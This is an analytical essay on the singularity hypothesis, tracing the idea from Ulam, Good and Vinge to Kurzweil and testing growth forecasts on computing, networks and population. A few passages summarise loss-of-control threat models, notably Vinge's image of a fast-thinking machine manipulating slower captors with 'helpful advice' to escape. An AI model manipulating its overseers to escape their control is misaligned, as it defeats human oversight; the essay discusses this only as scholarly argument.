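# The singularity hypothesis: accelerating returns, the intelligence explosion and the social power of machines

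## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a break in human history. Its supporters usually picture a loop in which people build machines good enough to help design better machines, those help design the next ones, and each round comes faster than the last. Many supporters and critics also attach the prediction that such machines would hold more social power than people do, where social power is the capacity to shape what others do or the options they have. A person can accept either prediction without accepting the other.

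### Where the idea came from

The term "singularity" comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on the early theory of computing and died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society and sent a draft to Robert Oppenheimer that December. In the draft, Ulam (1957) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The text around this sentence is not about intelligent machines. It covers von Neumann's worry that later generations may lose interest in abstract science, and then his sense of humour.

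Von Neumann came closer to the modern idea elsewhere. In a remark from organism.earth's collection of his quotations, he calls progress in control and in communicating information "explosive". He used the same word for machines that build machines, in a passage that *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes at length. He thought that an automaton below some critical size can only make simpler automata, while one above that size can make automata more complex than itself.

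The idea that history speeds up is older still. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) traces it to the American writer Henry Adams, who in 1904 proposed a formula for the acceleration of technology and suggested measuring it by coal consumption. In 1909 he drew history as a curve bending towards the vertical and calculated that the climax would come in about 2025.

The British statistician I. J. Good put a machine at the centre of the story several times. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. He thought it could end in utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined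 building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and cheaper successor. By "explosive" he meant progress far faster than anything yet seen in any science, and he guessed it would come in 1978.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the most widely quoted version of the hypothesis. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how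 to keep it under control".

Quotations of this passage often omit the proviso. The philosophers David Chalmers, who defends the argument in *The Singularity* (2010), and David Thorstad, who rejects it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), both end their quotations before it. The omission does no harm in a discussion of growth rates, but in a discussion of power it removes the most important words, because Good was certain about the explosion and treated human control as conditional.

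Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, gave the idea its present name. Chalmers dates the first use to a 1983 opinion article, but Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a symposium that a NASA laboratory co-sponsored, spread the term. Vinge expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He argued that progress would speed up once minds better than ours drove it, and that this progress would include making even better minds. He called the result a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered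 superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, then brought the idea to a popular audience in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His version rests on accelerating returns, the claim that each technical advance speeds up the next. Eden and colleagues report that he dates the singularity to around 2045 and describes it as a "rupture in the fabric of human history".

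Several of the early dates have passed, including Good's 1978 and Adams's 2025. Good also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built by the end of the twentieth century. These misses are evidence against predicting dates by extrapolating a curve. They are much weaker evidence against Good's loop, which has no date and begins whenever a machine can design better machines than its designers can.

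### Three claims under one name

"Singularity" now covers at least three separate claims, and writers slide between them easily.

One claim is that technology is improving faster and faster, and will go on doing so. Eden and colleagues set out the usual argument that technical progress has long been accelerating, that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for several more decades, and that if it does, it will transform bodies, minds, societies and economies. The argument concludes that this transformation is likely. Human engineers with growing budgets could produce all of this progress without machines designing anything. Vinge thought that such a future, without superhuman minds, would bring only an excess of new technology that nobody properly absorbed.

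Another claim is that there is a horizon, a point past which prediction fails. The analogy is to black holes, where an outside observer cannot see events beyond a certain boundary. Vinge reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out what technology might do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". This claim is about what people can know, and one kind of mind well beyond the human would be enough to make it true. If biologists raised a generation of people whose thinking nobody else could follow, and progress then levelled off, there would be a horizon without an intelligence explosion.

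The intelligence explosion is Good's loop, and it doesn't depend on either of the other two claims. If chip-making stalled for thirty years and a new algorithm then produced a machine better at design than its makers, Good's reasoning would still apply. Chalmers is close to this position. In 2010 he thought software was the bottleneck and distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends, but he still took the explosion seriously on a scale of centuries. An explosion also need not make everything after it unpredictable, just as a spectator who can't foresee a grandmaster's next move can still predict that the grandmaster will beat a novice. In his 1962 essay, Good forecast overpopulation because medicine would eliminate disease, unemployment because robots would be efficient, and an American and a Russian machine meeting by satellite and deciding to merge, though he may have been wrong on every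 count.

Chalmers also distinguishes between machines getting smarter and machines getting faster. For the speed version, he quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, who in 1996 imagined computing speed doubling after every two years of work by its designers. Once the designers are computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Speed alone may not achieve much. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life.

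Chalmers treats Good's sense of "singularity" as central. In this sense, it is an intelligence explosion that comes from machines designing better machines, whether or not speed also explodes or anything goes to infinity. Zhang and colleagues use "singularity" for the end state, "intelligence explosion" for the process that leads to it, and "recursive self-improvement" for the mechanism that drives the process.

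### A quantity, its growth and a break

Eden and colleagues found two features in every account of the singularity, acceleration and discontinuity. Building on their work, Thorstad describes a singularity hypothesis as the claim that the growth of a particular quantity will accelerate and that this growth will produce a discontinuity in human history.

Different writers apply the hypothesis to different quantities. Adams used coal, Kurzweil uses the computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, economists use output, and the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson uses the rate at which energy flows through a given mass. Thorstad uses the general intelligence of artificial agents, which is also what Good's argument requires. Evidence about one of these quantities is not automatically evidence about another, so a chart showing that computation has become cheaper supports a claim about intelligence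 only if someone also shows how the two are linked.

The hypothesis also has to specify the size of the break, and Thorstad collects some of the answers. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two AI researchers who defend the hypothesis, require general intelligence at least a hundred to a thousand times the human level. Chalmers describes a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Growth therefore has to continue long after machines match human intelligence.

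### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Writers use "accelerating" loosely, and much of the dispute depends on which kind of acceleration they mean. A quantity that starts at 1 might gain 1 every year (linear growth), double every year (exponential growth), or equal 1/(1 − t/10) after t years (hyperbolic growth).

| Year | Adding 1 a year | Doubling each year | 1/(1 − t/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
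| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 10 |
| 9.99 | 10.99 | about 1,017 | 1,000 |
| 9.999 | 10.999 | about 1,023 | 10,000 |

Halfway through the decade, the hyperbola is the lowest of the three curves. It reaches the straight line at year 9 and is still slightly below the doubling curve at year 9.99. It overtakes the doubling curve about three and a half days before the decade ends. At year 10 the formula divides by zero and the value is infinite. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. Nobody expects to observe an infinite quantity, so the formula must stop describing the world by then at the latest.

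The hyperbola rises so sharply near the end because its doubling times shrink. The exponential curve doubles every year forever, while the hyperbola takes five years to double the first time, two and a half the second and one and a quarter the third. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into exactly ten years. Yudkowsky's accelerating computers follow the same pattern.

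Growth can also be measured in absolute or percentage terms. Absolute growth is the amount gained, so going from 1 to 2 is the same as going from 2 to 3. Percentage growth is the gain relative to the starting amount, so going from 1 to 2 is the same as going from 2 to 4. The straight line has constant absolute growth, so its percentage growth falls from 100% in the first year to 10% in the tenth. The doubling curve gains more each year in absolute terms, but its percentage growth stays at 100%. Only the hyperbola accelerates on both measures. Its percentage growth rises from about 11% in the first year to 100% between year 8 and year 9.

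A steady exponential trend, of the kind people often cite for computer hardware, rises by larger amounts each year but at a constant percentage rate. If the vertical axis is rescaled, any ten years of the curve look like any other ten, so the curve by itself gives no reason to expect a break in one decade over another.

Thorstad thinks that exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. Intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. He says that the most common model is hyperbolic, and cites one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He objects that hyperbolic growth is an enormous assumption and needs an equally strong argument. That seems right, but it is less clear that the singularity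 hypothesis depends on hyperbolic growth. If machines went from human level to a thousand times that level in twenty years, at a constant percentage rate, most people living through it would probably call it a break in history.

### The argument in six premises

Put together, the growth claim and the power claim make a chain:

1. Computing and communications improve at an accelerating rate.
2. Machines become able to do the research that improves them.
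3. The resulting loop speeds up and does not die out.
4. It lasts until machines far exceed people.
5. Greater intelligence brings greater social power.
6. People cannot keep control of the machines, or recover it once lost.

Chalmers's own argument covers the middle of the list. He argues that there will be AI at human level, that AI more intelligent than the cleverest human will follow soon after, and that AI vastly beyond that will follow soon afterwards. He claims each step only "absent defeaters", that is, if no disaster, loss of interest or deliberate effort prevents it. His conclusion is about what some future machine could do, and none of the three steps settles who would give orders to whom.

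Other writers treat the last two premises as part of the break itself. In Thorstad's summary of the hypothesis, which he argues against, the growth ends with artificial agents firmly in control of human destiny. This expectation dates back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

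Vinge does argue for premise 6. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly and can communicate with the prisoner only in a limited way. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge also thinks that building strict rules into the machine would fail, because rules tight enough to be safe would leave it weaker than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. The first argument depends on the earlier premises, since it assumes a huge advantage in speed. The second assumes much less and applies to any machine whose restrictions put its owner at a disadvantage, including one that is nowhere near superhuman.

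The premises therefore depend on one another less than their numbering implies. Premise 1 makes premise 2 more likely, but a single discovery could make premise 2 true without any trend. Premises 5 and 6 could hold even if 3 and 4 fail. If governments and firms handed enough decisions to machines of ordinary ability and then could not take them back, people would have lost control without an intelligence explosion.

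## Accelerating returns in computing and communications

Ray Kurzweil is the best-known defender of the claim that computing and communications improve at an accelerating rate. He has presented it as a law since at least 2001, with graphs, a formula and dates, so readers can now compare it with what actually happened.

### A series of S-curves

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolution speeds up because it uses the products of each stage to make the next. The first cells took billions of years to appear, the main animal body plans took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. He regards technology as a continuation of this process because people use each generation of tools to build the next.

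No single technology can sustain exponential growth. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveling off as engineers exhaust the approach. Growth stays exponential only if a different approach takes over as the old one flattens.

Computing is Kurzweil's main example. Electromechanical calculators processed the 1890 United States census, and relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits followed. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits. Gordon Moore of Intel observed in the mid-1970s that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every 24 months. Kurzweil prefers to track price-performance, the calculations per second that a fixed sum buys, because it includes improvements in computer design and lets him compare a vacuum-tube machine with a laptop.

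Price-performance is a good measure for Kurzweil's purpose, and it supports his point that the end of one technology need not end the trend. But it can't show that a successor will always arrive in time. The trend has run through five technologies, which gives only four transitions as evidence. For the next transition, Kurzweil listed several candidates, including three-dimensional chips, carbon nanotubes and quantum computers.

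He also applies the law to technical progress as a whole, whose rate he says doubles every decade. From this he calculated that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure follows if each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 10,240 in the tenth. A rate that doubled smoothly would give about 14,800 years. A larger problem is that nobody has a unit for a year of progress. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, charts milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, with steadily shrinking gaps between them. But Theodore Modis, a physicist whose list of milestones Kurzweil used, later became a critic.

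### Growth in the growth rate

Price-performance, or computing per dollar, is easier to check. Kurzweil plotted it for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and found that the line curved upwards. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He called this "double" exponential growth, meaning that the percentage rate of growth itself grows exponentially.

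His explanation includes a small mathematical model in which computers improve in proportion to what engineers know about building them, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing power available. These assumptions produce only exponential growth. To get faster-than-exponential growth, Kurzweil adds that spending on computation is also growing exponentially, so that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power multiplied by spending. *The Six Epochs* gives the same reason without the mathematics, describing how the computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to revenues above a trillion dollars by 2005, with research budgets to match.

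In Kurzweil's model, the percentage rate at which computers improve rises because spending on them grows. If spending levelled off, computers would still improve exponentially, but the rate would stop rising.

Kurzweil never expected the curve to reach infinity. Unlike hyperbolic growth, doubly exponential growth is finite at every date. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) reports that an appendix to his book *The Singularity is Near* (2005) derives formulas that could give hyperbolic growth, but dismisses them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter. The book's epilogue estimates the computing capacity of the universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, which he calls "decidedly finite". In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he says he uses "singularity" as a metaphor for a change too radical for people to comprehend with their present intelligence.

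### How the forecasts have fared

Kurzweil's 2024 book reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation. Exponential growth continued, but the gain was much smaller than his 2001 essay implied. According to the formula he fitted to twentieth-century data in that essay, price-performance should have doubled about every 14 months in 2000 and every 11 months by 2023. The total gain between 2005 and 2023 would then have been about 220,000-fold, roughly twenty times what he reports.

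Kurzweil now gives the doubling time as about sixteen months, longer than the one year he gave in 2001. In 2001 he emphasised that the line on his graph was not straight, but in a later interview with the radio programme Science Friday he called it "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means a constant percentage rate of growth. The new graph starts in 1939 and so leaves out some of the slow early decades that made the old line bend, but the main reason for the difference is that the rate did not keep rising.

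In 2001 he also predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain in about 2023. He put that capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The latest figure he gave Science Friday was 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, which is about 150 times too little. The shortfall could be smaller, because the forecast assumed that neural-network calculations would cost at most a hundredth as much as those of a conventional processor, and the figure for the latest machine on the graph may not include that saving. In the interview he also said that matching human abilities would take about a trillion calculations per second and that this was on track for 2029. If he meant a trillion per dollar, the requirement for $1,000 is 10¹⁵, a twentieth of his 2001 figure.

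Other forecasts are easier to check. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, but in 2024 he still described transistors reaching their physical limits as a future event. He expected computers to read and model written language by the second decade of the century and then to read the world's literature. This describes today's language models quite well, though he expected them a few years too early. His forecast that by 2009 computers would "disappear" and that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina in full-immersion virtual reality did not come true. Neuroscientists also lack the detailed understanding of every region of the brain that *The Six Epochs* predicted within two decades.

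Kurzweil knew that hardware alone would not produce intelligence, and he thought the most promising way to develop the software was to scan the brain and copy its design. Language models instead gained much of the predicted capability by learning from text. His prediction about capability was more accurate than his account of how engineers would achieve it, so its success only weakly supports the theory behind it.

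His two famous dates are still ahead. His prediction for 2029 is that a machine will pass the Turing test, meaning that it can't be distinguished from a person in a text conversation. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under stricter rules than the test usually has. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes a stronger version, that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can do. A machine could pass the test and still be unable to repair a boiler, so people may disagree in 2029 about whether he was right.

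Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity comes from a calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs from his 2005 book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then add 10²⁶ calculations per second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so a year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all those brains. Kurzweil chose this second point as the singularity because he did not think the first would expand intelligence profoundly enough.

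AI Impacts saw no reason why a billion should be the right number, or why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. The calculation also needs the percentage rate to rise a great deal, because price-performance would have to double roughly every five months to go from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. If the figures from the different books are comparable, and price-performance doubles every sixteen months from 135 billion per dollar in 2023, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ in about 2036 and 10²⁶ in about 2076. Spending ten times as much would bring the later date forward by only about four and a half years.

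Kurzweil nonetheless wrote in 2024 that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", though he described a smaller increase in intelligence than before. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045, while his 2024 book says "many millions-fold". The slower hardware trend, like Good's and Adams's missed dates, is a reason to doubt the predicted date more than the intelligence explosion itself.

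### Computers that build networks, and networks that build computers

Kurzweil thinks communications have grown even more explosively than computation. Kurzweil (2006) recalls that in the mid-1980s the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, doubled each year from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and then 40,000. He assumed the doubling would continue and predicted that ten years later the network would be growing from 10 million nodes to 20 million to 40 million, and that everybody would then notice. The forecast was excellent, and it required only a constant percentage growth rate.

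During the internet boom of the late 1990s, many investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every 90 days, and people who expected such growth to last lost a lot of money. CAIDA, a research centre that measures the internet, says traffic may have grown that fast for a few months in 1995 and 1996, but doubled roughly every 12 to 18 months for the rest of the decade. Doubling every 90 days for six years would have multiplied traffic about 16 million times.

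In an entry for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil points out that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas by 2004 they used computers that worked out many details of the next generation's design. Better chips also improve network equipment, and networks let designers in different countries work on the same chip.

Networks also let computers share learned skills. Kurzweil's team spent years training one research computer to recognise continuous speech, using thousands of hours of recordings. Anybody could then download the finished patterns in seconds, whereas a person who has learned French can't pass it on that way. Current AI systems also learn from text and images gathered over networks, and Kurzweil lists this supply of data, along with better algorithms, among the reasons for AI's recent breakthroughs.

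Software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, make it possible to share work as well as skills. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) mentions AI systems that help to write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. A human researcher spends twenty years or more growing up and studying before a laboratory can hire them. If software can do the job, the laboratory can run another copy, and the size of the research team depends on how much computing the laboratory can afford.

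Mutual improvement doesn't have to raise the growth rate, though. Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, but growth in price-performance has not sped up since 2001. One plausible explanation is that better tools were needed just to keep the rate from falling, because sustaining Moore's law has required more and more research.

### What a larger network is worth

People often support the communications half of the argument with Metcalfe's law, named after Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard. It states that the value of a network grows with the square of its number of members. In a network of n people, each can contact n − 1 others, so the number of possible pairs is n(n − 1)/2. Doubling the membership from one million to two million raises the number of pairs from about 500 billion to about two trillion, and by Metcalfe's law makes the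 network four times as valuable.

Odlyzko and Tilly (2005), in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, argue that the law significantly overestimates the value of a network. They say the mistake is to assume that "all connections or all groups are equally valuable" (quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Researchers*, 2005). Most people, for example, would miss their closest friend's number far more than a stranger's. They propose that value grows as n log n, where n is the number of members. The rule follows if a member's second most useful contact is worth half as much as the best one, the third a third as much, and so on, because each member's contacts are then worth roughly log n in total. Under this rule, a network that grows from one million to two million users becomes about 2.1 times as valuable.

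Merging two separate networks of 1,048,576 members each would raise their combined value by 100% under Metcalfe's law and by 5% under n log n.

Odlyzko and Tilly also thought that Metcalfe's law made the behaviour of real networks hard to explain. Under the law, a large network and a small one gain equally from connecting, yet large networks have often refused to connect. However, the gain per member is unequal. If a network of a million people joins one of a thousand, each person in the small network gains a million possible contacts and each person in the large one gains a thousand. The large network's members may reasonably not care about connecting, so refusal is weaker evidence against Metcalfe's law than it first appears.

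Metcalfe replied in *Metcalfe’s Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks* that his law had never been evaluated numerically, "certainly not by me". He called it "a vision thing", mostly applicable to small networks approaching critical mass, and challenged his critics to test their own formula. *Metcalfe’s Law*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, supports Metcalfe on the grounds that companies such as Facebook and Tencent became much more valuable as they grew, in much the way he had guessed. This evidence is relevant but hard to interpret, because a company's value also depends on how well it sells advertising, and firms get better at that as they age.

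The choice between Metcalfe's law and the n log n rule matters less for the singularity hypothesis than one might expect, because neither turns exponential growth in users into faster-than-exponential growth in value. If the number of users doubles every year, the network's value quadruples every year under Metcalfe's law, which is faster but still a constant percentage rate. Under n log n, the value slightly more than doubles each year, and its growth rate falls gradually towards doubling.

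The choice of rule does matter if the network's members are researchers who enlarge the network. If a population of n AI researchers grows at a rate proportional to n², growth is hyperbolic and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date, whereas a rate proportional to n log n gives doubly exponential growth, which stays finite at every date. Ord gets the doubly exponential result by assuming that each researcher becomes a little more productive as the population grows, because ideas spill over between researchers. He later found that Kurzweil had suggested the same equation for the same reason.

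### Cheaper computing and bigger budgets

A laboratory can get more computing because each dollar buys more or because it spends more dollars, and charts of total computing combine the two. If a laboratory's budget doubles every year while price-performance doubles every sixteen months, its computing power grows about 3.4-fold a year, doubling roughly every seven months. On a chart, this could be mistaken for accelerating returns, but more than half of the growth, measured in doublings, comes from the budget. If the budget stops growing, the doubling time lengthens to sixteen months.

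Spending on computing can't outgrow the economy forever. If it doubled every year from a trillion dollars, the annual level Kurzweil expected the world to reach by 2030, it would pass $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, in less than seven years. The size of the economy doesn't limit how cheap computing can get in the same way, although Ord notes that Moore's law has itself needed increasing amounts of labour and capital.

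Better algorithms add a separate source of growth by getting more work out of the same chips. Ord describes recent models that calculate total AI labour by multiplying the available computing by the efficiency of the software. Kurzweil's price-performance graph leaves out software efficiency, so it may understate progress in AI, but it is still the longest record available for judging whether the percentage growth rate has risen.

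| Period | Doubling time of computing per dollar | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | 3 years | Kurzweil's 2001 essay |
| 1950–1966 | 2 years | Kurzweil's 2001 essay |
| Around 2000 | 1 year | Kurzweil's 2001 essay |
| 1939–2023 | about 19 months on average | Calculated from the figures he gave Science Friday |
| 2005–2023 | about 16 months | Kurzweil's 2024 book |

The average for 1939 to 2023 uses his start and end points, 0.000007 and 135 billion calculations per second per dollar. Their ratio is about 19 quadrillion, close to the 20 quadrillion in The New Republic's *The Prophet* and well below the 75 quadrillion he mentioned on air.

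Subtracting the early doublings and those since 2005 from his total gain since 1939 leaves about 29 doublings in the 39 years from 1966 to 2005, or roughly one every sixteen months. This estimate mixes two sets of machines, so it could easily be off by a month or two, and it averages over faster and slower spells, including the yearly doubling he saw around 2000. Still, it matches the rate since 2005. The percentage rate does seem to have risen, but mostly before about 1970, when computing was growing from a few machines into an industry. Since then, computing has become cheaper at a fast and fairly steady exponential pace.

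## What past growth curves can and cannot predict

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a formula in *Science* for the size of the human population. The formula fitted almost two thousand years of estimates and predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026.

### A formula for world population

In most animal populations, crowding slows growth because the members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can improve its own living conditions. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

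dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

They fitted the solution of this equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical gap between formula and data was about 7%. Because the exponent is so close to 1, this is almost exactly hyperbolic growth.

| Middle of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
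|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For about three decades the real population was larger than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". By 2000 the population was below the prediction, and by 2025 the prediction was sixteen times too high.

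World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970, according to *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, and is now below 1%. The formula implies a rate of about 72% a year for mid-2025.

Fertility fell as incomes rose. More children survived, schooling made each child more expensive to raise, and women gained access to contraception and paid work. The formula could not include any of these causes because its only variable is the number of people. Its growth rate rises with that number, so no choice of constants would have made growth slow as the population increased. The three researchers did want fertility to drop, and proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the average family at a little above two children. The world average is now about 2.2 children per woman, mostly because of families' own decisions, although China used coercion.

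The date's stated uncertainty of five and a half years measures how precisely the data determine the date if the formula is right, but doesn't include the chance that the formula is wrong. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that changing the exponent to 1.17 and the date to about 2100 also gives a reasonably good fit.

Von Foerster and his colleagues were also impressed that the predicted date had become more stable over time. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the population data of his own day, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Such stability is weaker evidence than it looks. A similar equation fitted to eight centuries of income per head in Britain, France and Sweden reaches infinity around 2020. It gives much the same date if the data stop in 1900, yet no such runaway growth occurred.

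### Why an S-curve can pass for an exponential

Thorstad uses the population forecast to warn that fast growth often gives way to logistic growth, the standard mathematical form of the S-curve. A logistic quantity grows almost exponentially at first, but its percentage growth rate falls as it approaches a fixed ceiling.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Theodore Modis, the physicist whose milestones Kurzweil borrowed, centres his case on the claim that every natural process that seems exponential eventually turns out to follow an S-curve. However, the early parts of the two curves look the same. The example below compares a quantity that doubles every year with two that follow S-curves, starting at almost the same growth rate but with different ceilings.

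| Year | Doubling | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 506 |

In year 3 the lowest figure is only 6.5% below the highest. With data as noisy as von Foerster's, nobody could tell the curves apart by then. In year 10 the highest figure is eleven times the lowest.

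Kurzweil writes of the "knee" of an exponential curve, where growth begins to look explosive. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) places the knee at no more than about 13% of a logistic curve's ceiling. At that point the logistic curve is roughly 13% below the matching exponential, and beyond it the difference becomes noticeable. He concludes that computing and other technologies can grow only about tenfold after the knee.

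The conclusion doesn't follow from the shape of the data. If growth still looks exponential, the ceiling is probably at least eight times the present level, but it could be a million times higher. Modis gets his factor of ten by treating the knee as the point where an S-curve begins to bend away from the exponential, but a pure exponential has no knee.

According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Kurzweil maintains that he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. The paper criticizes both men and argues that Modis's confidence in S-curves deserves the same scrutiny as Kurzweil's confidence in exponentials.

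People who expect a curve to flatten also get the timing wrong. Nearly everything that grows must flatten eventually, but that doesn't tell us when. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the International Energy Agency kept forecasting in its annual World Energy Outlook that solar installations would level off, while they kept growing. Its other example is a team at the Wharton business school that fitted a flattening curve to measurements of AI capability in early 2026, and the next model beat the forecast.

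### Who chooses the milestones

Modis also objects to the evidence for accelerating progress in general. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) describes compiling 28 "canonical" milestones in the history of the universe, most of them clusters of several events, from thirteen sources. He defined the complexity added by each milestone as inversely proportional to the time until the next one. Under this definition, shrinking gaps automatically mean that each milestone adds more complexity than the last, so the choice of milestones determines the curve.

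Kurzweil plotted these milestones alongside other lists and presented the result as evidence from fifteen independent sources. Modis objects that one of the fifteen, his own list, was an average of thirteen of the others. People also remember recent events in more detail than remote ones and are likely to name more of them, a bias that adding more lists would not correct.

The two curves make different predictions. In a later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis says that an exponential trend would have brought new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he has seen none. The logistic trend put the next one at around 2033. But this test depends on judging correctly whether a milestone has occurred. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which fits the same kind of curve to a list of fourteen milestones, counts AI as the latest, years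 ahead of 2033. It still finds that complexity is now at its maximum, although it can't calculate the figure for AI until the fifteenth milestone arrives.

### Population, technology and output

Economists have a better-developed explanation for the long acceleration. Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), starts from the fact that many people can use the same idea at once. If each person has a small chance of inventing something useful, a larger population makes faster technical progress. Kremer also assumes that, for most of history, better technology mainly fed more people and left incomes near subsistence. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which gives hyperbolic growth.

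Kremer found roughly this pattern in population estimates going back a million years. He also tested it without relying on a single curve, by comparing regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, when Europeans began to reconnect these regions, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which was also the order of their populations. These are only four cases, and the regions differed in other ways, such as which animals people could domesticate, but the comparison is still better evidence for a mechanism than a good fit to one series. Kremer also allowed population growth to fall once people became rich, so population need not reach infinity in the full version of his model.

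Total output grew even faster than population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) uses estimates in which the average person in the year 1 produced about $444 a year and needed $400 to survive. The $44 surplus per person grew in proportion to population, so the total surplus, which is that amount times the number of people, grew with the square of population. The paper's hyperbolic pattern covers the years up to 1973.

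David Roodman, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied more careful statistics to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) models output as a path that random shocks push up and down, with an expected growth rate that depends on the economy's current size. The model gives a range of probable futures from any starting point. Roodman compared these ranges with what happened next at each stage since about 10,000 BCE, and most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the predicted range.

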